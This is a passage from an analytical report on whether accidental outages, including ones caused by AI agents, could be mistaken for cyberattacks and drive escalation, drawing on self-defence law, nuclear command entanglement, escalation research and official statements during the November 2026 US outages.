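| View | Was A's strike lawful? | May B use force in reply? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| There must really have been an armed attack | No, whatever A believed | Yes, if A's strike was itself an armed attack | Leaders who fear a second blow may not care about later liability |
| A reasonable belief is enough | Yes, if A checked what it could in the time it had | Unclear, because a state normally has no right of self-defence against lawful force | B suffers for something it did not do, and A is the first judge of its own caution |
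| A did wrong but is less to blame | No, but good faith may soften the consequences | Yes, as under the strict view | The UN's rules on state responsibility do not list mistake among the accepted excuses |

The strict view fits the words of Article 51 best, but it would not stop a conflict that had already begun. A's mistaken strike would give B a legal ground for striking back. B's use of force must also be necessary, however, and if A stops and admits its error, B has little left to defend itself against.

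Measures short of force carry a similar risk. The UN's International Law Commission, which drafted the rules on state responsibility, considers that a state acts at its own risk if it responds to a suspected wrong with acts that would normally be unlawful. If state A disabled state B's servers in retaliation and B was innocent, A would be responsible for the damage.

### The argument over vague thresholds

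Governments deliberately keep their thresholds for using force vague. In 2018 the Pentagon wrote that it would "retain some ambiguity regarding the precise circumstances" of a nuclear response. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Strategy and Policy* (2022), a factsheet on the 2022 policy, claims that this approach "complicates adversary decision making". A NATO spokesperson also told reporters at the 2014 summit that ambiguity could be a deterrent, according to IBTimes UK's *Nato Summit 2014* (2014). The reasoning is that an attacker who knew the threshold would know how much damage it could do without being punished.

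A vague threshold also leaves a government free to do nothing. If NATO had promised to respond to any cyberattack that blacked out a capital, an accidental blackout wrongly blamed on Russia would put the allies under pressure to keep that promise. Deciding case by case gives them time to find the mistake.

Critics reply that an attacker may cross the threshold for nuclear use without knowing it. The Arms Control Association's *New Nuclear Posture Review Sends Mixed Signals* calls the 2022 policy "risky". The Pentagon has the same worry about its rivals' doctrines, and warned in the 2022 review that the United States might "unknowingly cross a misunderstood or ambiguous threshold" for nuclear use.

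Critics can also object that a rival cannot learn from any of these doctrines how the government would weigh evidence. In 2018 the Pentagon wrote that adversaries must understand that the United States can identify them, but it did not say how certain it would need to be. In 2022 it expressed "high confidence" in detecting and characterising attacks, but that claim rested on sensors, which cannot show why a payment system has stopped. British and US legal officials have said that a state need not publish its evidence before responding. In a 2015 UN report, experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, recommended that states substantiate their accusations, but the report is not binding. The legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell has argued that self-defence should require clear and convincing evidence. The International Court of Justice has not settled what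 standard of proof applies, and one of its own judges, Rosalyn Higgins, criticised the 2003 judgment for not stating one.

None of these doctrines explains how a government would treat an incident caused by AI agents that nobody had ordered to attack. The nearest passage, in the 2022 review, commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions about using its nuclear weapons. This would stop a machine from ordering a launch but would not help the human judge whether an outage was an attack.

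A government could be open about evidence while staying vague about how much harm it would tolerate. Vagueness about evidence is harder to defend because, in the model by Baliga and colleagues, the risk of wrongful punishment weakens deterrence. The best objection is that attackers would learn how much doubt they need to create. A government could answer much of this objection by publishing the steps it will take and keeping the required level of confidence secret. For example, A could announce that it will ask the operators and their software vendors for their records before using force over an outage, unless lives are in immediate danger.

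## How do civilian networks reach into nuclear command?

Under both the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review and Russia's current doctrine, a non-nuclear attack on the systems that control nuclear forces could lead to nuclear use. Those systems share satellites, cables and electricity with other users, so a civilian outage could affect them, or leaders could believe that it had.

### What NC3 does and what it shares

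Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, equipment and procedures that let leaders learn of an attack, decide on a response and send orders to nuclear forces. The American system is the best documented. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes its two basic requirements. A president's launch order must always get through, even after an attack, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without the president's authority.

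The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that nuclear command uses 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. In *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, Harvey calls the part designed for Cold War nuclear scenarios the "thin line". A larger everyday layer handles routine business and crisis management, so officials would be using it during a stand-off, before anyone fired a missile.

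| Part | Nuclear role | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Early-warning satellites and radars | Detect and track missiles | Conventional missile defence; some radars also track objects in space |
| Hardened communications satellites | Carry orders and conferences | Conventional forces |
| Commercial cables and other links | Carry some of the traffic between posts and bases | Businesses and households |
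| Electricity | Runs ground stations and command posts, which also have generators | Everyone on the same grid |
| Navigation satellites | Supply exact time; carry detectors for nuclear explosions | Conventional forces, telephone networks, banks |

A failure among commercial AI agents would be unlikely to affect the warning satellites, which the armed forces run themselves. It could more easily disrupt commercial communications links, which nuclear planners have relied on from the start. In the 1950s, the United States planned to alert its bomber bases partly over commercial telephone networks, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*.

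Nuclear command's dependence on civilian networks may be growing. Cortino and Murphy write that the Pentagon is moving towards internet-like networks and digital services that may not be proven under every kind of disruption. Hays and Miniero (2024), in *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, warn that digital upgrades to satellites also give intruders more ways in. Acton (2019) writes in *For Better or for Worse* that cost-cutting since the Cold War has left the US system with fewer backups. Governments do not publish which companies carry which circuits, so outsiders cannot tell how much traffic would stop if one carrier failed.

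### Acton's argument

Entanglement is the sharing of networks, satellites or facilities between nuclear forces and civilian or conventional military users. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace set out its dangers in a 2018 article, "Escalation through Entanglement". Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, give a shorter version, which runs roughly as follows:

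1. A country uses the same satellites to warn of nuclear missiles and to help intercept conventional ones.
2. In a conventional war, its enemy attacks the satellites so that its own conventional missiles can get through.
3. The country loses part of its nuclear warning as well.
4. Its leaders can see the loss but not the motive, and an enemy planning a nuclear strike might also begin by attacking those satellites.
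5. They respond with threats or strikes of their own, which the enemy may misread in turn.

Acton distinguishes three ways in which the fourth step leads to the fifth.

| Route | What leaders fear | What they might do |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis instability | The enemy is about to destroy their nuclear forces | Disperse missiles, put bombers on alert, make nuclear threats or, in the extreme, use a few weapons first |
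| Misinterpreted warning | The enemy is about to use nuclear weapons | Threaten nuclear retaliation, or strike the weapons that are attacking their satellites |
| Damage-limitation window | If the war turned nuclear later, they could no longer find and destroy the enemy's missiles | The same, but soon, before they lose more |

Russia and China worry about losing their nuclear forces to a surprise attack, so crisis instability applies mainly to them. The United States worries about this much less, but the other two routes do not depend on that fear. American leaders could conclude from a blinded satellite that a strike was coming even if they were sure their submarines would survive.

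In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) extends the argument about deliberate attacks to faults. If a nuclear control system failed during a crisis because of bad design or old parts, its owner might blame a cyberattack. The operators might be especially tempted to do so if they would otherwise be blamed. A false missile alarm is disproved when no missiles arrive, but no comparable event would disprove a suspected cyberattack.

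Acton adds that finding no sign of an attack will not reassure leaders who think they probably could not detect one. Suppose an official puts the chance of an attack at 36 per cent, as in the stand-off example, and investigators find no trace of an intruder. The official could rule out an attack if every attack left traces, but if only half did, the chance would fall to 22 per cent.

Real cyber operations can mislead in other ways. Acton notes that a victim may mistake spying for sabotage, because analysts need time to work out what malware can do. Malware aimed at a conventional network may spread to a nuclear one. The victim may also blame its current opponent for a third country's operation. Acton cites the precedent of Solar Sunrise, when the government "assumed" Iraq was the culprit, as the White House official Richard Clarke recalled.

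### Lindsay and later work

*Thermonuclear Cyber War* (2017), by Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, describes a cyber commitment problem that arises when one state has broken into another's nuclear systems. Suppose A has hidden code in B's network that could block B's launch orders. If A reveals the code, B will remove it, so A keeps quiet. B still believes its nuclear threats are credible, while A believes they are empty, so in a crisis each may expect the other to back down. This secrecy also makes real faults harder to explain. A state that had planted such code would deny it, so B would have little reason to believe A's denial after an ordinary failure.

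More recently, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* examined how the structure of the networks affects which of these dangers matters most. If a state runs everything through a few central command posts, a rival has more to gain from attacking them, which can encourage deliberate escalation. Complex and entangled networks instead raise the risk of inadvertent escalation.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* reports on a wargame with 580 players that tested several of these ideas. Players who feared that their own nuclear systems were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons, which is some evidence against the simplest fear, that such doubt leads straight to a first strike. But the doubt did make them more willing to delegate launch authority or automate parts of the process, which would make an accidental launch more likely. Players with access to the enemy's systems were more dangerous,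 because overconfidence led them to attack its nuclear forces more aggressively.

Critics also dispute Acton's premise. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* (2021) points out that several countries have struck weapon systems able to carry nuclear or conventional warheads without causing a nuclear war. It adds that an attacker who cannot tell which weapons are nuclear will find a disarming strike harder to plan and may decide that attacking any of them is too risky. Peczeli and Bahney (2021) note that nuclear and conventional systems were already side by side in the Cold War.

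These replies work well for bombers and missiles but less well for networks. Fear of escalation may lead a commander to spare a shared satellite, but it cannot prevent a software fault. The record of past strikes is less reassuring because it includes no case in which a nuclear power lost part of its warning system in a war with another. Acton's sequence and his critics' confidence therefore both remain untested.

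### Fifty missiles out of contact

There is a record of faults in nuclear systems, though not of attacks on them. Early on 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact for about 45 minutes with 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the US land-based long-range missiles.

The first explanations for the ICBM outage varied. Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) relayed reports of a power failure. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) reported that officials then described a fault in the underground cables linking the launch centres to the silos, and said they had no indication that a foreign government or terrorists had hacked the system. Voice of America's *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (2010) reported that investigators suspected a faulty circuit board at a control centre.

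The Air Force sent troops to inspect the silos at once, and they found no damage or sign of sabotage. Experts also found that the same type of part had failed at two other missile sites, which gave investigators an ordinary explanation. Officials said they could still have launched the missiles. The White House received its briefing on Tuesday, three days later, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

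Conditions were favourable because the Air Force owned the broken equipment and could inspect it, the world was calm, and no rival stood out as a suspect. If the same circuit board had failed while American and Russian ships faced each other, an inspection would have found the same evidence, but officials might not have waited for it.

### From Ukrainian modems to German turbines

The Viasat attack of February 2022 shows how far damage can spread through a shared commercial service, although it did not involve nuclear systems. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview*, modems in Ukraine began flooding the satellite network with traffic shortly after 03:00 UTC on 24 February, as Russia invaded. Engineers forced them offline, but other modems took their place. From about 04:15, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network within 45 minutes.

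The intruders had entered through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the network that staff used to manage customers' modems. From there they sent ordinary management commands that overwrote part of each modem's memory. An intruder who gains access to a tool for updating thousands of customers' modems at once can also use it to disable them all.

Some of the modems belonged to the Ukrainian armed forces and government agencies, according to *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case summary hosted by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre. The manufacturer Enercon used others, in Germany and elsewhere, to monitor and control 5,800 wind turbines with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. Enercon called the loss collateral damage. It had reconnected more than 95 per cent of the turbines by 19 April, eight weeks after the attack, and many wind farms had no backup link, according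 to Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* (2022).

The turbines kept generating, and only the remote link failed. If they had stopped, German officials would have had to explain a large loss of power just as Russia invaded Ukraine, 75 days before Western governments publicly blamed Russia for the attack. NATO would have had to consider whether someone had meant to attack a member state.

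### How an AI outage could reach nuclear command

An outage caused by AI agents could affect NC3 in three ways, and the most plausible one leaves the warning sensors and launch links working.

The least likely case is a direct failure, in which a commercial agent, or a cloud service that agents have overloaded, is itself part of NC3. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon has sought to use commercial systems in future NC3 improvements. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said the command would use AI to speed up human decisions while keeping a person in the loop. A 2024 law states as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Neither the Congressional Research Service nor Cortino and Murphy identifies any commercial AI agent already working inside NC3, though secrecy would probably hide one. Isolation from the public internet would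 protect against overloads like the one in the invented example, but Acton warns that isolation is never perfect.

An outage could also cut off outside services that NC3 needs, such as electricity, commercial communications or fuel deliveries. Bases have generators and the military has its own satellites, so an outage of a few hours would probably do little harm. But backups can fail together. If a command post's main and reserve lines come from two companies that manage their networks through the same cloud region, an overload in that region could take out both. Only a government can check for such overlaps, and only if its suppliers know and disclose whom they depend on.

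The third danger is that leaders lose the information they use, alongside sensor data, to judge an alert. Cortino and Murphy list reports from commanders, secret intelligence and open sources among the inputs to NC3's monitoring function. In 1978 Odom doubted a false report because of the radar it came from. An officer with a less obvious clue would want to know whether the rival's leaders were in their capital, whether its ships had moved and what its ministers were saying. Much of that information arrives over ordinary networks, through news services, commercial satellite images, shipping data and telephone calls.

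Suppose a radar in A reports a possible launch at 15:00, during the hypothetical outage. Like nearly all such reports, it is harmless, but the duty officer cannot open the shipping data and the foreign ministry is not answering. The officer also knows that somebody may be attacking A's networks, so a report that colleagues would have dismissed the day before now looks like part of a coordinated attack.

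A false report would only have to coincide with the outage, and the two could plausibly overlap by chance. American officers held 147 conferences on possible threats in the 18 months to June 1980. At that rate, a day-long outage would have nearly a one in four chance of overlapping with at least one. The modern rate is not public and may be lower.

AI could also mislead officers without failing visibly. If two agencies use the same commercial model to summarise foreign news, and it mistranslates a statement by B's defence minister, both agencies may send the same wrong summary upwards. A person would still make every decision, but might treat the two summaries as independent confirmation.

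A's leaders might also order their hackers to disable the rented servers in B, believing that they were stopping an attack. If B's armed forces used the same data centre or the cables that serve it, B would lose military communications during a stand-off and would have to guess why. A would then have made, by mistake, the kind of attack that Acton warns about, although no one had attacked it.

Acton mainly advises governments to show restraint. He wants any cyber operation that might touch another state's nuclear systems, including shared networks, to require approval from senior political leaders. That would help with the servers in B, but he acknowledges that false positives, such as a malfunction that officials mistake for an attack, can happen without any cyber operation. A government can do more to guard against these by finding out in advance which of its own warning and communication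 services would stop if a commercial cloud region failed. The surest way is to disconnect its command posts from that region on a quiet day and see what stops working.

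## Have cyber incidents led to armed conflict?

No state has publicly gone to war over a cyberattack, although rival states have hacked one another for more than two decades. Many scholars find this reassuring. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* reports that decades of research have found that digital conflict does not usually lead to escalation. The evidence comes from records of past incidents, surveys, wargames and a few cases in which a government used force. Nearly all of it concerns deliberate attacks, so it bears only indirectly on accidents that governments mistake for attacks.

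### Twenty years of incidents

The Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset is the best-known record of hacking between pairs of rival states. Its compilers apply one set of coding rules to every incident, according to *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023). They rate severity from 1, for probing a network, to 10, for mass deaths.

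The current version of the dataset covers 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020, according to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*. Spying accounts for 61 per cent and simple disruption, such as flooding a website with traffic, for 28 per cent. Only 10.7 per cent seriously damaged the target's systems, and no incident rated higher than 6.

In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, two of the compilers, used an earlier version to study how victims respond. They counted 272 operations between 2000 and 2016, and 89 of them, about a third, drew a cyber reply within a year. Fifty-four of those replies were low-level, such as defacing a website, and replies were rarely more severe than the original operation. American operations against Russian and Chinese hackers made up 25 of the other 35. They conclude that rivals usually respond in proportion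 or not at all.

Some of the 89 may not have been replies, since rivals that hack each other constantly will often do so twice within a year. That would strengthen the conclusion. A more serious limitation is that the count covers only cyber replies, so it would omit any air strikes, sanctions or indictments made in response to hacking. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) reports optimists' wider claim that no cyberattack has yet drawn an armed response from a state. That claim rests on general knowledge of recent history, although an armed response would be hard to hide.

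Even if none of the 433 incidents led to armed force, the risk per incident could still have been as high as about one in 145. At that risk, a record with no such case would occur about one time in twenty. Serious incidents are much rarer, so the upper limit on their risk is higher. By the same standard, twenty serious incidents without an armed response would be compatible with a risk as high as 14 per cent each.

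Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026) notes that researchers rarely use transparent rules to measure escalation and often use the number or severity of incidents instead.

Wrong accusations are also a problem because the compilers rely on public reports of who was responsible. If a government blamed a rival for an accident and later withdrew the charge, the dataset would probably omit the case. If nobody discovered the mistake, the dataset could list an attack that never happened. In both cases, researchers could not use it to count mistaken accusations or see what followed them.

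### What the public would support

Valeriano and Jensen also surveyed 2,993 people in the United States, Russia and Israel about how to respond to an invented crisis, and reported the results in the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019). Respondents advised Green, a nuclear power in a territorial dispute with Purple, another nuclear power. The researchers randomly varied whether a cyber incident had started the crisis and whether Green could respond by cyber means.

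About one respondent in ten chose to escalate: 5.5 per cent of Israelis, 9.9 per cent of Americans and 15.8 per cent of Russians. Giving people cyber options was one of two changes tested, and neither seemed to affect their readiness to escalate, except in Russia, where people with cyber options were more inclined to calm the crisis. The options did affect which measures Americans chose. Without them, 110 recommended a show of military force, compared with 66 who had them. Valeriano and Jensen see cyber operations as an "offramp", a way to respond without fighting.

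Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in a 2019 paper that Americans were reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack even if its effects matched those of a conventional attack, according to *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021). The proposed explanation is that the wish for revenge conflicts with a feeling that virtual attacks are less threatening.

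Shandler and colleagues found that this difference disappears when people die. They divided 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel into five groups. Four groups each saw a different realistic but invented television report about terrorists attacking a railway, and the fifth saw no report. In two reports a train derailed and seven passengers died, and in the other two the attackers stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. For each type of attack, one report described hacking and the other described conventional terrorism. All respondents then rated their support for cyber and missile strikes on military and civilian targets.

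Support was lowest after the theft by hackers, about 0.4 points below the comparison group on a six-point scale. After the fatal hack, it was as high as after the fatal conventional attack. The two studies' results are consistent for bloodless attacks but not for deadly ones. This may be because Shandler's respondents were reacting to terrorists, whom people may want to punish whatever method they use. The American respondents' answers also varied little from one version to another, so the lethality finding comes mainly from Israel and Britain.

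Surprisingly, people who saw no report supported retaliation about as strongly as those who watched a report of passengers dying. In a follow-up with 737 people, respondents without details had imagined an attack with many casualties. If A's government announces an attack during the outage but cannot say what happened, the public may also imagine many casualties.

Anger explained much of the support for retaliation, while anxiety and a sense of threat did not. Shandler and colleagues cite research showing that angry people may want to punish somebody who resembles the attacker, even when they do not know who attacked. In a stand-off, B would be the obvious target for such anger.

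### What players do in wargames

Leaders may behave differently from the public. According to the Atlantic Council, Schneider studied wargames held from 2011 to 2016 and found that the participating government officials were reluctant to escalate. They used offensive cyber operations only after conventional strikes, and they worried that such operations would raise the risk of nuclear war. They held back partly because they thought cyberattacks were dangerous, whereas Valeriano and Jensen expect restraint because states can use cyberattacks safely.

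For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer had 115 teams play a national cabinet in a crisis with a nuclear-armed neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour took over a disputed region. In the second, it invaded the team's country and considered using nuclear weapons first. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour's nuclear launches, and some learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them.

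| What the team was told | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| It has the weapon, and its own systems are safe | 41% | 21% |
| It has the weapon, and so does the neighbour | 38% | 11% |
| Only the neighbour has the weapon | 28% | 0% |
| Neither has the weapon | 28% | 0% |

The groups averaged fewer than 30 teams each, so the nuclear use in the table comes from only a few teams. The pattern still fits the game's main finding, that overconfidence was more dangerous than fear. The researchers had described the weapon and the weakness in almost the same uncertain terms, but players had much more faith in the weapon. In the second scenario, just over 30 per cent of the teams that had not received the weapon included it in their plans anyway.

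However, fear led one team to give lower-level commanders the authority to launch a nuclear retaliation after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command systems. Under such orders, a commander who mistook an equipment failure for an attack, as officials might have done in Wyoming in 2010, would have had permission to launch.

The game does not show what people do when their systems fail. Players learned from intelligence that the neighbour could attack, but nobody lost contact with any missiles, so no team had to work out whether a failure was an attack. The teams also had no opponent who responded to their moves.

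### Why hacking is a poor tool for escalation

Cyber incidents have tended not to escalate into armed conflict, partly because of how hacking works. A state that wants to hit back hard may not have access to the right network, and breaking in can take months. If it does have access, the damage it can do may be small or easy to repair, and using the access may reveal it. The victim will rarely have suffered enough to make an armed response worth the risk.

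Erica and Shawn Lonergan add in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* that hacked networks are valuable sources of intelligence, which makes leaders reluctant to sacrifice them for an attack. They also argue that secrecy and deniability give both sides "breathing room" for tempers to cool. They make one exception, for entanglement with nuclear forces, which could cause a cyber operation to escalate unintentionally.

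An article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that scholars who doubt that cyber conflict will escalate base their case on the limited impact of cyber capabilities and on how states have used them so far.

Most of these limits apply only to an attacker. In the invented example, nobody had to spend months breaking in, nobody held back to protect a source, and the agents had no rule to make them stop. The Lonergans give good reasons to expect deliberate attacks to stay small, but those reasons don't extend to accidents. Their point about breathing room still applies to accidents, because it concerns how the victim responds.

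### When governments used force

The clearest case of a military bombing hackers in response to an attempted cyberattack occurred in Gaza. On 5 May 2019, the Israeli military announced that it had stopped a Hamas cyberattack on Israeli targets and then struck a building where it said the group's cyber operatives worked. It published little about what they had tried to do. Militants in Gaza had fired hundreds of rockets that weekend, and Israel was already bombing many other sites, so it might have hit the building anyway. Four years earlier, when the United States was already bombing Islamic State, a US drone strike in Syria killed Junaid Hussain, a British hacker who worked for the group.

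In both cases, fighting had already begun and the attacker was confident about whom it was hitting. These cases show that hackers can become military targets during a war, but they are weak evidence that hacking can start one. The incident dataset includes neither case because it excludes non-state groups.

Governments have more often used hacking in place of force. According to the Atlantic Council, after Iran shot down a US drone in June 2019 and ships were attacked, the United States responded with a limited cyber operation instead of air strikes. After Turkey shot down a Russian jet in November 2015, Russia responded with economic threats and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic to make it unusable.

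Governments have usually responded to destructive hacking with diplomacy or sanctions. After Iran attacked Albanian government systems in 2022, Albania considered invoking NATO's Article 5 but expelled Iran's diplomats instead, according to the Modern War Institute.

Two American decisions on 2 February 2024 allow a closer comparison. The US Treasury sanctioned six officials of Iran's Revolutionary Guards over the hacking of industrial controllers, including some at American water utilities. The same day, US aircraft struck dozens of targets in Iraq and Syria linked to Iran and its allies, because a drone had killed three American soldiers in Jordan. The deaths are probably the main reason the responses differed, which fits Shandler's finding about lethality.

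The war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026 mostly shows what hackers do once a war has started. Federal agencies warned in April, two months into the war, that Iran-linked hackers were targeting industrial controls. Any American military response to those attacks would be hard to separate from the rest of the conflict, so the war cannot show whether such attacks would have provoked a military response in peacetime.

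France's response to the October 2026 supermarket attack is a better test, because France had normal diplomatic tools available. It used them instead of force against Iran. But it had four weeks to investigate, and no French leader had to decide on the night of the attack whether another was coming.

### Why the calm record may not carry over

The recorded incidents differ from a large AI outage in size, cause and the time leaders had to consider them. Nearly all were small, and a state had chosen how far each would go. Most governments had weeks or months to decide whom to blame. A region-wide AI outage could be larger than almost any incident in the dataset, and leaders in a stand-off might have to respond the same afternoon.

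The hypothetical outage killed nobody, but a similar accidental failure in ambulance dispatch might kill people without warning. If A's public believed B was responsible, Shandler's results suggest that it would support retaliation as strongly as after a bombing.

The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points out that nobody has seen cyber operations used in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers, and therefore advises against relying on them as a way out of one. A state that has endured many peacetime hacks without fighting has not been tested in such a crisis, which is when A's leaders would receive news of the outage.

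The search for a cause could produce misleading evidence. Once the outage began, A's engineers would examine networks more closely than usual, and they might find real spies from B who had been there for months. The chance of finding some is high, since spying makes up most of the known incidents between rivals. In calm times, a government that finds spies usually removes them and complains, but during the outage A could easily conclude that the spies had caused it. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines a possible crisis between the United States and China in which one side uses force after discovering hackers who could be preparing an attack.

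### Why restraint might still hold

Those who expect restraint can reply that an unexplained outage leaves more doubt than an ordinary hack, and that doubt makes people careful. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 60 per cent of players whose teams had only the weakness said in the first scenario that it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Shandler and colleagues cite research by Eric Jardine and Nathaniel Porter, which found that uncertainty about who was responsible sharply reduced public support for retaliation. According to Georgia Tech, Shandler expects that voters will not support retaliation after every attack.

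Focusing on the worst case also has risks. In the Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), an interview about cyber and nuclear risk, a researcher criticises comparisons with Pearl Harbor because they draw attention to events that may never happen. Data on cyber operations and nuclear weapons together are scarce, so the researcher prefers to start from the much larger record of cyber operations in general. The same approach is reasonable for AI outages, as long as nobody treats the general record as a measurement of AI outages themselves.

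The US outages of November 2026 are some evidence that officials show restraint. Iran was an obvious suspect, but officials still accepted an ordinary explanation. That was easier because the operators knew what they had changed, whereas the vendors in the invented example would not know that their agents were involved.

Doubt also restrains people only while they recognise it. A government that has wrongly blamed a rival is certain it is right, and in the wargame confidence was associated with nuclear alerts and riskier attacks. Doubt does not always lead to patience, either. In RAND's exercise about Los Angeles, uncertainty about a second strike made players more inclined to act first.

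The argument for restraint is therefore strongest while A's leaders accept that they do not know what caused the outage. It weakens once an official tells them that the traffic came from B and they take this as proof. Jardine and Porter's respondents could take the uncertainty into account because the researchers had told them about it, but A's public would have to hear about it from the government.

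## What should be said in the first hours of an outage?

In November 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, five large services failed within six days, and officials had to decide how much doubt to admit to the public. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 12 November, the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic communications on the 13th, Chase's banking services and United Airlines' systems on the 16th, and the National Security Agency's classified internal network on the 17th. All five operators reported ordinary faults, and no public evidence contradicts them.

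### Three statements that sound alike

Officials denied an attack in several ways that week, and the differences matter:

- "No evidence of an attack" means that investigators have not found signs of one. It may mean little if they have only just begun to look.
- "Evidence of no attack" means that they have found something that would be unlikely if there had been an attack, such as complete logs that account for every change.
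- "A known cause" means that they can explain the failure and have tested the explanation, for instance by undoing a change and watching the service recover.

An official could truthfully say there is "no evidence" of an attack both five hours and a week into an outage, but how much that should reassure people depends on how likely investigators were to have found evidence by then. Suppose the official initially puts the chance of an attack at 10 per cent, as in the invented stand-off. If investigators would find traces of only one attack in ten within five hours, finding nothing by then lowers the chance to 9 per cent. If they would find traces of nine in ten within a week, finding nothing by then lowers it to about 1 per cent.

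Knowing the cause of an outage does not rule out an attacker, because a technician can make a bad change by mistake or on purpose. Investigators have to ask both what the change did and why someone made it.

### What officials said and what they knew

The FAA's network became unstable at about 3:30 p.m. on 13 November. At 3:54 the agency halted departures nationwide, according to Burns, in *“Not Another 9/11” DHS Secretary Refuses To Rule Out Cyberattack*, and callers flooded the Department of Homeland Security to ask whether terrorists were attacking the country. Even basic information was unreliable at first. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, wrote that the failure affected every regional control centre, but the FAA later counted 17 of 22, as Business Standard reported.

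Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin spoke to reporters twice that day. Lynn's *Secretary Mullin Says “No Indication as of Yet” of a “Nefarious Attack”* has the fullest record of what he said.

| Date | What officials said | What was known |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November, shortly after 5 p.m. | Mullin: "no indication as of yet" of an attack, but "not ruling out anything" | Communications were failing at many control centres; the cause was unknown |
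| 13 November, after the FAA lifted the halt at about 8:15 p.m. | Mullin: "so far" no cyberattack, but nothing is certain | Data had overloaded old equipment; nobody had established why |
| 14 November | FAA head Bryan Bedford: no evidence of anything nefarious or of an AI problem | A contractor had been upgrading lines; the exact error was unknown |
| 15 November | Duffy: "no possible way" the FAA's AI planning tool played a role | The network had received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds; the FAA suspected sites in Texas and Arkansas |
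| 16 November | Mullin: AI may be overwhelming old systems | Chase blamed a software bug; Mullin's only stated basis was an unnamed industry contact |
| 17 November | Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton: "This is not a cyberattack"; Secretary of State Marco Rubio: the outages are "completely unrelated" | The NSA attributed that day's disruption to maintenance |
| 18 November | Mullin: "98 percent confident" that no adversary was responsible | Operators had given ordinary explanations; the FAA was still investigating its routers |

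Mullin's first remarks were mostly sound. He said what he knew, admitted what he didn't, and told people that controllers could account for every aircraft. He also called the ground stop and the Microsoft outage "separate issues." He appears to have been right, but he had little basis for saying so because nobody yet knew what had caused the ground stop.

That evening Mullin gave reasons for doubting an attack. Nobody had claimed responsibility, there was no "chatter", and investigators had found no "footprints" of an intruder, according to The Tribune's *No evidence of cyberattack or rogue AI in FAA outage*. After five hours, this was weak evidence. States rarely claim their hacking, and OpenAI and Hugging Face needed a week after July's intrusion ended to establish whose agents were responsible. Mullin acknowledged this by saying he would not rule out an attack.

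Press reports did not always keep his qualifications. Rediff's *FAA Outage* (2026) ran his remarks under a headline saying that the United States had ruled out a cyberattack, although the article quoted him declining to do so. Earlier that evening, Loving (2026), in *Homeland Secretary Assures FAA Crisis Is 'Not Another 9/11'*, had reported under the opposite headline, that he would not rule one out. When a spokesman gives a reassurance and a caveat in the same answer, many people will probably hear only one of them.

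Mullin did more damage on 16 November, when he told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry suspected new AI systems were rewriting code faster than old computers could handle. A day earlier, Duffy had ruled out a role for the FAA's own AI tool (Freedom Bunker, *AI Is Outrunning America's Cyber Defenses*, 2026). Matishak (2026), in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, judged that the two men's differing explanations had undercut the government's reassurances.

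The 98 per cent figure is also somewhat suspect. Francis's *Trump Goon Serves Up Dizzying Word Salad on Flight Chaos* (2026), published on 15 November, already carried the label "98% confused", so Mullin had probably used the number by then. If so, he kept the same number as engineers traced the flood of data and three more organisations reported failures, and applied it first to one outage and then to all of them. A real estimate would probably have changed. Clayton was also less certain than his best-known sentence suggests. On the day he said "This is not a cyberattack", he told another interviewer that he was "fairly confident", according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026).

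Some of the broader denials were also easy to misread, because hackers were at work that week. They had exploited a weakness in Optimizely, a web-testing service, to plant malicious code in websites associated with 178 organisations, including the BBC and HSBC, as Common Dreams' *'We Demand Transparency and Investigations,' Says Ramirez* (2026) reports. Officials were talking only about the outages, but anyone who heard that there had been "no cyberattack" and then read about Optimizely could reasonably have felt misled.

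### The call for a red team

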